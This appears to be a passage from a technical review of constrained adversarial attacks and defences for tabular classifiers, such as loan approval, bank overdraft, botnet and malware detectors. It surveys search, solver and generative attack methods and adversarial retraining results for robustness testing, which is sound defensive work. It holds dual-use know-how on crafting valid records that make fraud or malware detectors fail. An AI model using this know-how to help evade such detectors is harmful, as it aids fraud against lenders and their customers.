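CoEvA2 uses a single score, so a tester must decide in advance how much distance to accept for a given gain in the model's answer. Simonetto and colleagues introduced its successor, MoEvA2, in 2021. MoEvA2 treats the model's answer, the distance and the total penalty as three separate objectives. It leaves out the objective for the amount because that objective only made sense for overdrafts.

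The search compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the population contains these three records, and the model changes its answer when the probability falls below 0.5.

| Candidate | Probability of the correct answer | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
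| C | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |

A dominates C, so the search can discard C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are worth keeping. With CoEvA2's weights for these three objectives, the scores would be 1.3 for A, 20.9 for B and 1.5 for C, and the search would discard B first. But B is the only record that the model misclassifies, and it may need only a small correction to become valid.

MoEvA2 also starts from copies of the original record instead of random values, so the whole population is valid at the beginning. Mutations then move it away from the original. This starting point gives MoEvA2 the advantage that CoEvA2 got from its distance term.

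The search found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of Lending Club loans, while CoEvA2 found them for 17.2% of the bank's requests. But the loan model was a neural network, the bank's was a random forest, and the two problems had different rules, so the difference between these rates does not show how much the search improved on CoEvA2. Ghamizi and colleagues had tried separate objectives on their own problem and found only limited gains.

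### CAA

MoEvA2 is slower than a gradient attack. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) ran it for 100 generations with 100 offspring each, so the model had to score 10,000 new records for every starting record. CAPGD, a gradient attack, took ten steps from each of two starting points.

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MoEvA2 on the records for which CAPGD found no valid adversarial example. The table gives robust accuracy on the same Lending Club loans as in the previous section, with running time in brackets. Lower accuracy again means a stronger attack.

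| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% (5 s) | 10.7% (124 s) | 7.9% (83 s) |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% (1 s) | 0.8% (50 s) | 0.0% (10 s) |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% (1 s) | 24.1% (49 s) | 2.4% (13 s) |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% (3 s) | 55.4% (60 s) | 53.6% (57 s) |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% (4 s) | 0.8% (68 s) | 0.4% (23 s) |

CAPGD was much better on VIME, and MoEvA2 was better on TabTransformer. Across all four datasets and five networks, CAPGD succeeded on 477 starting records where the search methods failed, and MoEvA2 succeeded on 953 where the others failed. A tester who used only one of the attacks would overestimate the robustness of some networks.

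CAA succeeded more often than either attack alone because it counts the successes of both. Its main advantage is that it can save time. On RLN, CAPGD left so few loans for MoEvA2 to attack that CAA finished in a fifth of the time MoEvA2 took alone. When CAPGD fails completely, CAA is slightly slower than MoEvA2 because it has to run both. With TabNet on botnet traffic, for example, CAA took 182 seconds and MoEvA2 took 157.

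Simonetto and colleagues also tested BF*, a search that explores sequences of changes to a record. It beat CAA only once, reducing STG's robust accuracy on loan data to 53.0% in 191 seconds. Across all the tests, BF* succeeded on just five starting records that both CAPGD and MoEvA2 had missed. On TabNet with hospital data, BF* took nearly three hours, while CAA took 25 seconds and found far more adversarial examples.

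#### When the search stops too early

On botnet traffic, RLN withstood CAA only when the evolutionary search was short. A search of 100 generations reduced its accuracy from 97.8% to 94.0%, but 200 generations reduced it to below 40%, and 1,000 reduced it to zero. VIME's accuracy also fell to zero with a longer search, while TabTransformer and STG remained robust. Giving CAPGD more steps made no difference on this dataset.

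A longer search changed little on most datasets, lowering robust accuracy in only 4 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. A tester cannot know in advance which combinations will be affected, so a high robust accuracy is worth checking with a longer run.

Varying the perturbation budget is another way to check an attack. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5 to 1 for STG on loans, robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 38.5%, but it rose back to 48.9% when they raised the budget to 5. Every change allowed under a budget of 1 is also allowed under a budget of 5, so the attack with the larger budget must have missed valid adversarial examples for at least 10% of the loans. As with CoEvA2, the extra freedom may have led the search too far from the original records.

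### Giving the forest to a solver

An unsuccessful search doesn't show whether the model is robust or the search is weak. An exact solver can determine which, at least in principle. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) shows how to turn a tree ensemble into a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for the solution with the smallest distance from the original record.

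In the running example, an applicant with 9 open accounts out of 10 requests a loan of 10,000. A model made of two small trees adds the trees' outputs and accepts the application if the sum is above zero.

| Tree | Test | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan amount below 9,500? | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | Total accounts below 8.5? | +1.5 | −1 |

The original record scores −3, so the model rejects it. Let p be 1 if the loan amount is below 9,500 and 0 otherwise, and let q do the same for the second test. Let a₁ and a₂ be the "yes" and "no" leaves of the first tree, and b₁ and b₂ those of the second. A leaf's variable is 1 if the record ends up there. The conditions are

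a₁ = p, a₁ + a₂ = 1,

b₁ = q, b₁ + b₂ = 1,

a₁ − 2a₂ + 1.5b₁ − b₂ > 0.

Changing only the loan amount gives a score of 0, and changing only the total accounts gives −0.5. The solver therefore has to set both p and q to 1, which gives a score of 2.5.

Without business rules, the smallest change that solves the problem lowers the loan to just under 9,500 and the total accounts to 8, but leaves 9 open accounts and an instalment of 332.14. Adding the rule on accounts forces the solver to lower the open accounts to 8 as well. Another linear condition sets the instalment to 0.0332143 times the loan at a fixed rate and term. For a loan of 9,499, the solver would have to set the instalment to 315.50.

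Real trees need a few more such conditions. If a model tests whether the loan is below 9,000 and whether it is below 9,500, a "yes" to the first must imply a "yes" to the second. Kantchelian and colleagues also show how to require exactly one active category in a one-hot code.

Other business rules are harder to encode. The original encoding records only which side of each threshold a feature is on, so a rule comparing two amounts needs extra variables for those amounts. If the rate and term can change, the instalment formula contains products and powers of variables, which a linear program can't represent exactly. A tester could solve the problem separately for each combination of rate and term on offer.

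Because this method includes the model in the program, every solution is both valid and misclassified. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no valid adversarial example exists under the stated rules and budget. In CaFA, by contrast, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a solver only to repair an altered record, without regard to the model's answer.

#### Why exact methods run out of time

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even without business rules, so no known method solves every case quickly as models grow. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C".

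Suppose there are 13 clauses. Each gets its own tree, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and −13 if it is false. The total is 13 if all the clauses are true and at most −1 if any clause is false. Finding an input with a positive score is therefore the same as solving the puzzle, so a method that could quickly find such inputs for every tree ensemble could also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

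Models trained on real data can be easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues found optimal solutions for boosted trees and a random forest that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. But for a version retrained to resist attacks, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer. These experiments had no business rules, because each pixel can change independently.

The bank's forest has 500 trees of up to eight levels, which allows as many as 127,500 threshold tests. Ghamizi and colleagues tried the solver method on a smaller problem, the public home equity credit dataset HELOC, which has half as many features and rules that each involve at most two of them. After 20 hours, the method had produced no valid adversarial examples.

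That discouraging result may not be a fair test of the original method. Ghamizi and colleagues describe the attack as using a SAT solver, which works on true-or-false formulas, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi, a solver for mixed integer programs. The two kinds of solver can take very different amounts of time on the same problem. The failure also does not show that the model was robust, because the solver never proved that no solution existed.

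Kantchelian and colleagues offer a faster alternative that changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moves the score furthest. It calculates the effect of every single-feature change without running the whole model for each one. On loan data, however, changing only the amount would break the instalment formula at the first step, so a tester would have to recalculate the derived fields before comparing the candidates.

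### Checking properties with MLCheck

The tool in *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) looks for inputs that violate a property the developer has written down, without encoding the model under test. The developer uses "assume" statements for conditions on the inputs and "assert" statements for conditions on the model's answers.

For a lender, the property might be that asking for less money never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The developer assumes two valid applications with the same rate, term and accounts, the second for a smaller loan, and asserts that if the model accepts the first, it also accepts the second. The pair described earlier, an accepted loan of 10,000 and a rejected one of 9,900, would be a counterexample.

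MLCheck searches for counterexamples in a loop:

1. It runs the model on random inputs and trains a decision tree or neural network to imitate the answers.
2. It translates the imitation and the property into logical formulas.
3. The Z3 solver looks for inputs that violate the property in the imitation.
4. MLCheck runs those inputs through the real model. If they violate the property there too, it adds them to the test suite.
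5. If the imitation and the model disagree, it adds the model's answers to the training data and retrains the imitation.

The loop ends when it reaches a set number of samples. Since the solver works on a small imitation of the model, MLCheck can test any kind of model. But finding no violation doesn't prove that the real model has none, because the imitation may be wrong about the inputs that matter. Training the imitation on random inputs makes this worse for tabular data, since most of them would break the business rules. Starting from valid records would probably make the imitation more accurate on inputs that follow the rules.

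The assumptions must also account for features that depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, a fair model must give the same answer when a single sensitive feature changes and all the others stay the same. If the data use a one-hot code for sex, changing one entry from 0 to 1 leaves two active categories, so the second record is invalid. Similarly, two loans cannot differ only in their amount, because the instalment has to differ too. The developer must let dependent features change together and add the rules that link them.

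Sharma and colleagues evaluated MLCheck on 56 models trained on 24 datasets. They tested for unfairness, contradictions between categories (such as an entity classified as a dog but not an animal) and hidden triggers that force a particular answer. They report that MLCheck found violations in hard cases where other tools found none, with a comparable running time. None of these tests measures how well MLCheck would handle a long list of business rules.

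### When the model returns only a label

CoEvA2 and MoEvA2 use the model's probability to measure how close a candidate is to success. Some systems return only "accept" or "reject", so the search can't distinguish a candidate with a 51% probability of rejection from one with 99%, and it loses most of its guidance.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work on CAA, sets out ten scenarios that vary the attacker's knowledge of the model, the data and the rules. In two of them, the attacker can only query the model. The paper says in one place that these queries return the model's raw scores and in another that they return a binary output. A tester simulating an outsider has to find out which one the real system returns.

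HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predicted labels, starts from a record that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. It then tries small random changes around that point, uses their labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class, and repeats.

A point on the straight line between two valid loans can break the rules. Suppose the model rejects the running example's loan of 10,000 over 36 months but accepts a loan of 6,000 over 60 months with an instalment of 133.47. Halfway between them is a loan of 8,000 over 48 months with an instalment of about 233. This loan is invalid because the correct instalment for those terms is about 211 and the lender offers only 36 and 60 months.

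Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on network traffic, adding a step that makes the records respect the structure of tabular data. The constrained version gave each record a single valid connection state and took little extra time. This is encouraging for one-hot codes, but correcting a category code is much easier than satisfying a set of equations that share fields.

*Boundary on the Table* (2025) introduces another attack that uses the model's decisions, this one for tables with mixed feature types. It frames the attack as an optimisation that weighs the attacker's gain against a penalty for the change, subject to constraints. Its examples of constraints are freezing categorical features and limiting how many features change. Neither would make an instalment match its loan, so a lender would have to add its own equations.

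*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the constrained attacks CAPGD and CAA to newer networks that can make predictions for a new table without the usual training on it. As a control, it includes an "identity attack", which submits the original records unchanged. This measures how many errors the model makes without any changes to the records, so that a tester does not attribute those errors to the attack.

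The number of queries matters more to an outsider than to the model's owner. At the 2024 settings, an outsider using MoEvA2 would have to submit about 10,000 versions of a single loan application, and the lender would almost certainly notice. A tester with a copy of the model can run the same queries privately, and the valid records that make the model fail are just as useful for finding faults.

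## Generative models that output only valid records

MoEvA2 runs a new search for every record. A developer trains a generative model once on real records, and the model then produces each new record in a single pass or a fixed number of steps. If the model can output only valid records, the tester doesn't need a search or a filter to satisfy the business rules.

Many generative models for tables are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a record, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated records from real ones. Training doesn't include explicit business rules, so the generator learns a rule only to the extent that violations help the discriminator identify generated records.

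### How often ordinary generators break the rules

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, trained five generators, including three GANs, on six public datasets. They collected 4 to 31 rules for each dataset. One rule, for example, is that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading cannot be below the lowest. The table gives the share of generated records that broke at least one rule.

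| Data | Best generator | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Lending Club | 3.9% | 100.0% |
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 41.6% | 57.0% |
| News articles | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| Steel plates | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital patients | 78.2% | 99.9% |

The 3.9% for Lending Club would mislead a lender, because this study uses only linear rules, which excludes the amortisation formula. With the formula included, practically every generated loan would have failed, because continuous outputs almost never satisfy an exact equation. Upreti and Belle prove this property of continuous outputs in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026).

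### The constraint layer

Stoian and colleagues add a final step to the generator, called a constraint layer. It goes through the features in a fixed order. For each one, it works out the lowest and highest values that the rules allow, given the features it has already set, and moves the generated value inside those bounds:

new value = min(max(generated value, lower bound), upper bound).

Suppose the rules are that open accounts cannot be negative and cannot exceed total accounts, and the layer sets the total first. If the generator outputs 12 open accounts and a total of 10, the layer keeps the total. Open accounts must then be between 0 and 10, so the layer lowers them to 10. If the layer set open accounts first, it would keep the 12 and raise the total to 12. The developer chooses the order and so decides which feature the layer changes.

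When the layer sets a value, it also has to leave at least one valid choice for each value it sets later. Suppose the record also counts open mortgages, which cannot exceed open accounts, and the layer sets mortgages first, then total accounts, then open accounts. The generator outputs 3 mortgages, 2 total accounts and 4 open accounts. If the layer accepted the first two values, no number of open accounts would be valid, because it would have to be at least 3 and at most 2.

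To prevent this, the software combines the rules before training begins. "Mortgages ≤ open accounts" and "open accounts ≤ total accounts" together imply "mortgages ≤ total accounts", which doesn't mention open accounts. The layer applies this derived rule when it raises the total from 2 to 3, and then sets open accounts to 3. This procedure, called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, guarantees that every feature has at least one permitted value left, as long as the rules don't contradict one another. The number of derived rules can grow exponentially when many rules share features, but Stoian and colleagues did not encounter this.

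With the layer, no generator produced a record that broke any of the stated rules. The layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time for generating 1,000 records in 29 of 30 tests, and 0.27 seconds in the other.

A developer can include the layer during training, so that the generator adapts to it, or add it to a trained generator. Stoian and colleagues compared the two by training classifiers on the synthetic records and testing them on real ones. Including the layer during training usually improved the classifiers slightly. Adding it afterwards barely affected the classifiers but still made the records valid, which is what a tester needs.

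### Valid records that pile up at the limit

The layer moves every record that breaks a rule to the edge of what the rule allows. In the example, a record with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 became 10 out of 10, which describes a borrower who has never closed an account. If the generator often produces more open accounts than total accounts, the table will contain far too many such borrowers.

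Upreti and Belle show a severe case of this in records of New York taxi trips, where the drop-off must come after the pick-up. The times in the data span weeks, but a trip lasts minutes, so a generator can produce two plausible times in the wrong order. The layer then sets the drop-off almost exactly at the pick-up, so the trip lasts almost no time.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures how much the distribution of generated gaps, such as the time between pick-up and drop-off, differs from the real one. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Averaged over two taxi rules, the distance was 0.574 with the constraint layer. It fell to 0.099 when the generator produced a pick-up time and a positive duration, and the software added them to get the drop-off time. For accounts, the same approach would generate the numbers of open and closed accounts and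 add them to get the total.

On Lending Club, the constraint layer did little harm, with a distance of 0.131. Generating every gap directly was much worse, at 0.657. For example, a large group of real borrowers have no closed accounts, and this method cannot reproduce them because its continuous output is always above zero. Upreti and Belle therefore recommend choosing a method for each rule separately.

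Records at the limit are still valid and can be good tests. But if most of the records are at the limit, testers learn little about ordinary customers.

Upreti and Belle also had to correct a bug in the layer's published code that affected equations written as pairs of inequalities. The proof that every record is valid covers the method but not the code that implements it, so it is still worth checking the output separately.

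### Rules with alternatives

Linear rules also cannot express alternatives. If a lender offers only 36- and 60-month terms, the closest linear rule requires a term between 36 and 60 months, which also allows 48. "If" rules cause the same difficulty. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives an example from house sales, where any house in two particular ZIP codes must cost more than $400,000.

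Their new layer accepts rules joined by "or", which also covers "if" rules. Each feature can have several permitted intervals instead of just one, and the layer moves an invalid value to the nearest edge of a permitted interval. For example, if a term can be 36 or 60 months but nothing in between, the layer changes 45 to 36 and 50 to 60.

Looking ahead is harder with alternatives. Suppose the lender's system offers loans above 15,000 only over 60 months and holiday loans only over 36. The rules are:

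- amount ≤ 15,000, or term ≥ 60;
- not a holiday loan, or term ≤ 36.

No term satisfies both second halves, so at least one of the first halves must hold. A holiday loan therefore cannot exceed 15,000. Without this derived rule, a layer that sets the purpose and amount before the term could produce a holiday loan of 20,000, for which no term is possible. The software derives such rules automatically before training.

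Stoian and Giunchiglia compared the new layer with the older one on five datasets. The older layer could enforce only the linear rules, but the violations below count all the rules. The table gives the range over five generators for four of the datasets.

| Data | No layer | Linear layer | New layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 7.3–22.8% | 3.6–8.9% | 0% |
| Lending Club | 7.1–70.4% | 2.6–81.9% | 0% |
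| HELOC | 44.9–80.6% | 0–26.6% | 0% |
| House sales | 100% | 2.6–100% | 0% |

Across all five datasets, the linear layer left more than half of the records invalid in 5 of the 25 combinations of generator and dataset.

Discarding invalid records and generating more is the obvious alternative to the new layer. For 1,000 Lending Club records, this took 1.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.14 seconds with the layer, a difference that hardly matters to a tester. For house sales, however, every generated record was invalid, and this method had not produced a full set after 24 hours.

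Each alternative in a rule must still be linear, so a rule cannot express the amortisation formula. A developer can leave the instalment out of the generator and have the lender's code calculate it from the other fields.

Diffusion models can apply rules while they generate records. *Constrained Tabular Diffusion for Finance* (Cardei, Munoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects the record after every denoising step and can calculate a field's limit from any function of the other fields. The method generated 300,000 Lending Club loans with no violations. Without enforcement, 90% of the loans broke the rules.

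However, about 90% of the real loans broke those rules too. The rules selected safe borrowers, for example by requiring a credit score of at least 720; they did not define which loans are possible. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about validity, but it does show how a tester could get many records of a rare kind. Cardei and colleagues also generated 100,000 mortgage holders with incomes above $300,000 and debt-to-income ratios above 40%, a combination absent from their data, so nobody can check the other fields of these records against real cases.

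### Turning a generator into an attack

A generator that produces valid records does not look for ones that the model gets wrong. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, add that aim with two changes. The generator receives an existing record instead of random numbers and outputs an altered version. Its training then minimises

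generator's usual loss − α · (classifier's loss on the altered record) + β · (size of the change).

The first term keeps the records realistic. The second rewards alterations that make the classifier wrong, and the third keeps the alterations small. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

Suppose the classifier correctly rejects an application, and the generator alters it to show 10 open accounts out of a total of 9. The constraint layer lowers the 10 to 9, and the classifier scores the repaired record. If the classifier still rejects it, training adjusts the generator. Over many applications, the generator learns a general way of altering records, and it then needs only one pass for each new application. Training uses the classifier's gradients, so a random forest would need a neural surrogate.

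Dyrmishi and colleagues converted four generators and tested them on three neural networks and four datasets. Only the generator based on WGAN, an older type of GAN, was consistently effective. The table compares its best version with iterative attacks on the TabTransformer network. An attack succeeds if the altered record is valid, within the budget and misclassified.

| Data | Error on unaltered records | Constrained PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | Best WGAN attack |
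|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 9% | 85% | 59% | 85% | 60% |
| Hospital patients | 22% | 61% | 53% | 64% | 22% |
| HELOC | 28% | 27% | 38% | 100% | 95% |
| Steel plates | 35% | 45% | 46% | 74% | 54% |

The success rates appear to include records that the network already misclassified, so an attack has found new errors only if its success rate exceeds the network's error rate. The WGAN attack did not exceed that rate on hospital data against any of the three networks. On HELOC and steel plates, it beat both gradient attacks against all three networks, but MoEvA2 did better still. The comparison also slightly favours the WGAN attack, because its column reports the best of three versions: without the constraint layer, with it during training, and with it only after training.

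The layer mattered most where generators often broke rules. On HELOC, the WGAN attack succeeded on 33% of records without the layer, 73% when the researchers added it after training and 95% when they included it during training. Against another network, RLN, adding it after training worked better (93%, compared with 46% when it was included during training), so a tester should try both.

The paper gives the budget as 0.05 in the text but 0.5 with the results, so it is hard to compare these success rates with those from other studies.

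#### Is it faster?

Speed is the main argument for this kind of attack. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, a blog post by one of the attack's designers, describes generators as far more efficient than iterative methods. Once trained, the WGAN attack with the constraint layer took at most 0.16 seconds to generate its records for each dataset.

But training the generator took between 2 and 25 minutes, and Dyrmishi and colleagues did not time the iterative attacks. In the earlier tests on Lending Club, CAPGD took at most 5 seconds and MoEvA2 about one or two minutes. The data and computers may differ, but if a MoEvA2 run takes a minute, a generator that needs 6.5 minutes of training saves time only from the seventh run. A developer who changes the classifier may also have to retrain the generator, because it was trained to fool the old version. The generator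 is therefore most likely to save time when a tester attacks the same classifier with many records.

### Sequences of transactions

All these generators produce one record at a time, so they cannot ensure that this month's balance follows from last month's. *PersonaLedger* (Yuan, Farnan and colleagues, 2026) generates whole histories of card purchases and payments by combining a language model with an ordinary program. The language model proposes what a customer does, and the program tracks the account balances.

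Each history begins with a written description of an invented customer, including their job, habits, income and credit limit. The system then works through one day at a time:

1. The program gives the language model the date, the state of the accounts and the last seven days of conversation.
2. The language model plans the day and proposes transactions.
3. The program checks them against its rules.
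4. If a check fails, the program explains the problem and asks for a correction. Otherwise it updates the accounts and moves to the next day.

The main rules for the accounts are

new cash = old cash + income − payments to the card,

new card balance = old balance + spending − payments + interest + fees,

and the card balance must stay between zero and the credit limit. Suppose a customer owes 9,400 on a card with a limit of 9,500 and the language model proposes a purchase of 150. The balance would be 9,550, so the program rejects it. If the customer first pays 500 from their cash, the balance falls to 8,900 and the purchase brings it to 9,050. The program also checks due dates and charges subscriptions until the customer cancels them.

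Yuan and colleagues show why the program is necessary with a history that the language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote without it. The customer went to the same supermarket six times in nine days, subscriptions disappeared after the first month, and a payment exceeded the balance because the model made an addition error. The supermarket trips are only implausible, but the addition error violates an equation. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

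The published dataset has 30 million transactions by about 23,000 invented customers and contains no real customer's data. A bank could use it to test a fraud detector on long histories, or change the program's settings to see how a model performs under lower credit limits or a price shock. The program logs every check, so a tester can trace how it produced each transaction.

However, PersonaLedger generates histories without using the classifier under test, so it does not search for the classifier's errors. The failures show how often the classifier is wrong on these invented customers, not how easily somebody could fool it. A tester could start an attack from these histories and use the program to check that the altered versions are still valid.

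The benchmark's examples of identity theft are not adversarial either. Yuan and colleagues insert one day of another customer's transactions into a history and test whether models can find them. The best model's AUC was 0.87 on one-month histories and 0.79 on three-month ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A tester who builds cases this way should rerun the rules, because the inserted purchases could take the card over its limit.

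Some of the rules also exclude real histories. A customer who pays too much, or returns a purchase after paying the bill, can have a negative card balance, and interest or fees can push a balance above the limit. PersonaLedger's balance range excludes both cases, so a bank that wants to test them has to change that rule first.

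## What testing and retraining with valid records has shown

Valid adversarial examples can be used for training as well as testing. In adversarial retraining, the model's owner adds them to the original training set with their correct labels and trains the model again. In adversarial training, the owner instead generates new examples in every round of training by attacking the current version of the model.

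### Retraining the bank's model

Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas on 4,000 valid adversarial examples from their search, CoEvA2. Each was a request that the model had accepted but should have rejected. Before retraining, CoEvA2 had succeeded on 8.45% of requests. After retraining, they ran it on 4,000 other requests and it found no valid adversarial examples.

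The drop from 340 to zero is too large to be due to chance, but the forest may have learned only to reject more overdraft requests near the bank's ceiling. CoEvA2 rewards large overdrafts, and its successful runs reached the ceiling, so most of the 4,000 examples probably asked for about the same amount. In that case, CoEvA2 would fail because it pushes every request towards the ceiling, but a thief who asked for half as much might still succeed. Running the search without the reward for large amounts would test this, but Ghamizi and colleagues do not report such a run.

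The forest may also have become stricter in general. All 4,000 added examples are labeled "reject", and the second test started only from requests that the bank should reject, so a model that rejected every request would pass. Ghamizi and colleagues do not give the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary requests, so it is unclear whether the model now rejects honest customers more often.

To reduce this risk, they suggest that the bank run both models and treat a request as a likely attack if the original accepts it and the retrained one rejects it. In all other cases, the bank follows the original. The share of these disagreements that are attacks depends on how common attacks are. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack and the models disagree in this way on 2% of honest requests, the bank would investigate about 20 honest customers for every attacker.

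### Why stopping one attack is weak evidence

The bank wants to know whether any thief could get a bad request accepted. The second run of CoEvA2 shows only that this program, with one set of goals and settings, no longer succeeds. CoEvA2 also produced the training examples, so the retrained model was better prepared for it than for any other attack.

Training a model on examples from one attack sometimes also protects it against another. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of film reviews on sentences from TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms. The classifier's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 17.7% on TextFooler's sentences, and from 12.2% to 27.5% on sentences from PWWS, another synonym-replacement program whose output was not used in training.

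The same researchers found no such benefit for a random forest that detects malicious Windows programs. They retrained it on examples from MoEvA2, the successor to CoEvA2, and then attacked it with AIMED, which edits the program files themselves. The forest detected 75.8% of AIMED's altered programs, compared with 76.3% before retraining. The results probably differ because the two text attacks make the same kind of change, while the two malware attacks do not.

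Even the original attack may succeed if it runs longer, as CAA did against the RLN network on botnet traffic. Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) considered only defences that use adversarial training, because they judged that all other kinds fail against attackers who know about them.

### Training on invalid records

Invalid records make poor tests of a model, but they might still be good training data, and they are much faster to produce. For malware, PGD takes 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED takes 45 seconds, partly because it runs each altered program in an isolated environment to check that it still works. If training on the faster examples protected a model equally well, its owner would not need to generate valid ones for training.

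Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on text, botnet traffic and malware. For botnet traffic, the valid attack was FENCE, which changes related network features together. All of its examples satisfied the known rules, and none of PGD's did. The table shows how many records from the valid attack (FENCE for botnets, AIMED for malware) each model detected, and how well the model performed on ordinary data.

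| Model | Added training examples | Detected under valid attack | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | None | 0% | AUC 0.975 |
| Neris botnet | PGD | 100% | AUC 0.973 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 100% | AUC 0.966 |
| Virut botnet | None | 70.8% | AUC 0.800 |
| Virut botnet | PGD | 100% | AUC 0.788 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 100% | AUC 0.719 |
| Malware | None | 76.3% | Accuracy 90.6% |
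| Malware | PGD | 76.8% | Accuracy 90.6% |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | 75.8% | Accuracy 90.6% |
| Malware | AIMED | 95.2% | Accuracy 91.2% |

For botnets, the invalid examples protected the models as well as the valid ones did and harmed ordinary performance less, but for malware they were useless. The text results fell in between. Training on misspelled film reviews raised accuracy on TextFooler's sentences to only 9.3%, about half of what training on TextFooler's own sentences achieved. Using four times as many misspelled sentences still gave lower accuracy than training on TextFooler's.

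To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks moved each record. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On the botnet data, the similarity between PGD's and FENCE's changes was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks made their largest changes to the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD's records were impossible, but they exposed the same weakness as FENCE's. For malware, the similarity between PGD's and AIMED's changes was only 0.39.

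The same could happen with loans. If a model relies too much on the loan amount, training it on a record with a changed amount and the wrong instalment may still reduce that reliance. But if the weakness is in a feature that the invalid attack barely changes, adding more of these records will not help.

The MoEvA2 result is a reason for caution about lists of rules, because all its malware examples obeyed the researchers' written rules, but nothing guaranteed that a working program could have those features. MoEvA2 changed little besides byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed features describing the functions that a program imports. AIMED's changes were also far larger, so the experiment cannot show how much of the failure was due to unrealistic examples and how much to small changes.

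Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of invalid examples brings no improvement, a larger number never will. Three problems, none of them financial, are weak evidence for such a general rule. But the result suggests a low-effort trial: the owner retrains on a small batch of invalid records, then runs a valid attack. This test requires valid examples even if training turns out not to. Without FENCE, the researchers could not have known that training with PGD had worked.

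### When a robust model is just a strict one

TabularBench tests adversarial training on a larger scale. Simonetto and colleagues used CAA, which combines a gradient attack with an evolutionary search, to evaluate more than 200 neural networks, and published the results on a leaderboard. The five datasets are Lending Club loans, botnet traffic, phishing addresses, intensive care patients and the malware data. The number of rules linking features ranges from 7 for malware to 360 for botnet traffic.

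Five types of network were trained with and without adversarial training, and some runs also added synthetic rows. The table shows the Lending Club results without synthetic rows. As in the earlier tests of CAA, the percentages cover only loans that the borrower failed to repay.

| Network | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Under CAA, ordinary training | Under CAA, adversarial training |
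|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training did not always improve robust accuracy in Simonetto and colleagues' figures, although they write that it did. It made STG and TabNet almost useless. After the training, TabNet predicted that every borrower would repay. Because about 80% of borrowers do repay, its overall accuracy still rose from 65.6% to 79.9%, according to the fuller results in the preprint. A lender who looked only at overall accuracy would think the training had improved the model.

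TabNet failed in the opposite way on phishing addresses. Its robust accuracy rose from 11.0% to 91.8%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. The preprint's figures imply that TabNet flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing. The attack tries to make a phishing address look legitimate, which is difficult when the model flags most legitimate addresses too.

The gain for TabTransformer on loans was mostly real. Out of 1,000 borrowers, about 200 will default. With ordinary training, the network catches about 140 of them and wrongly rejects about 306 borrowers who would repay. With adversarial training, it catches 148 and wrongly rejects about 357, roughly 50 more, but an attack that used to succeed for most defaulters now rarely works. The AUC, which measures how well the network ranks borrowers across all thresholds, fell only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.711. Moving the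 threshold might therefore avoid some of the wrong rejections.

#### The effect of rules and synthetic rows

For networks trained in the ordinary way, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to an attack that ignores the rules and robustness to one that obeys them. The first attack would therefore have been a poor guide to which networks are robust. After adversarial training with synthetic rows, the two kinds of robustness rose together for three of the five types of network.

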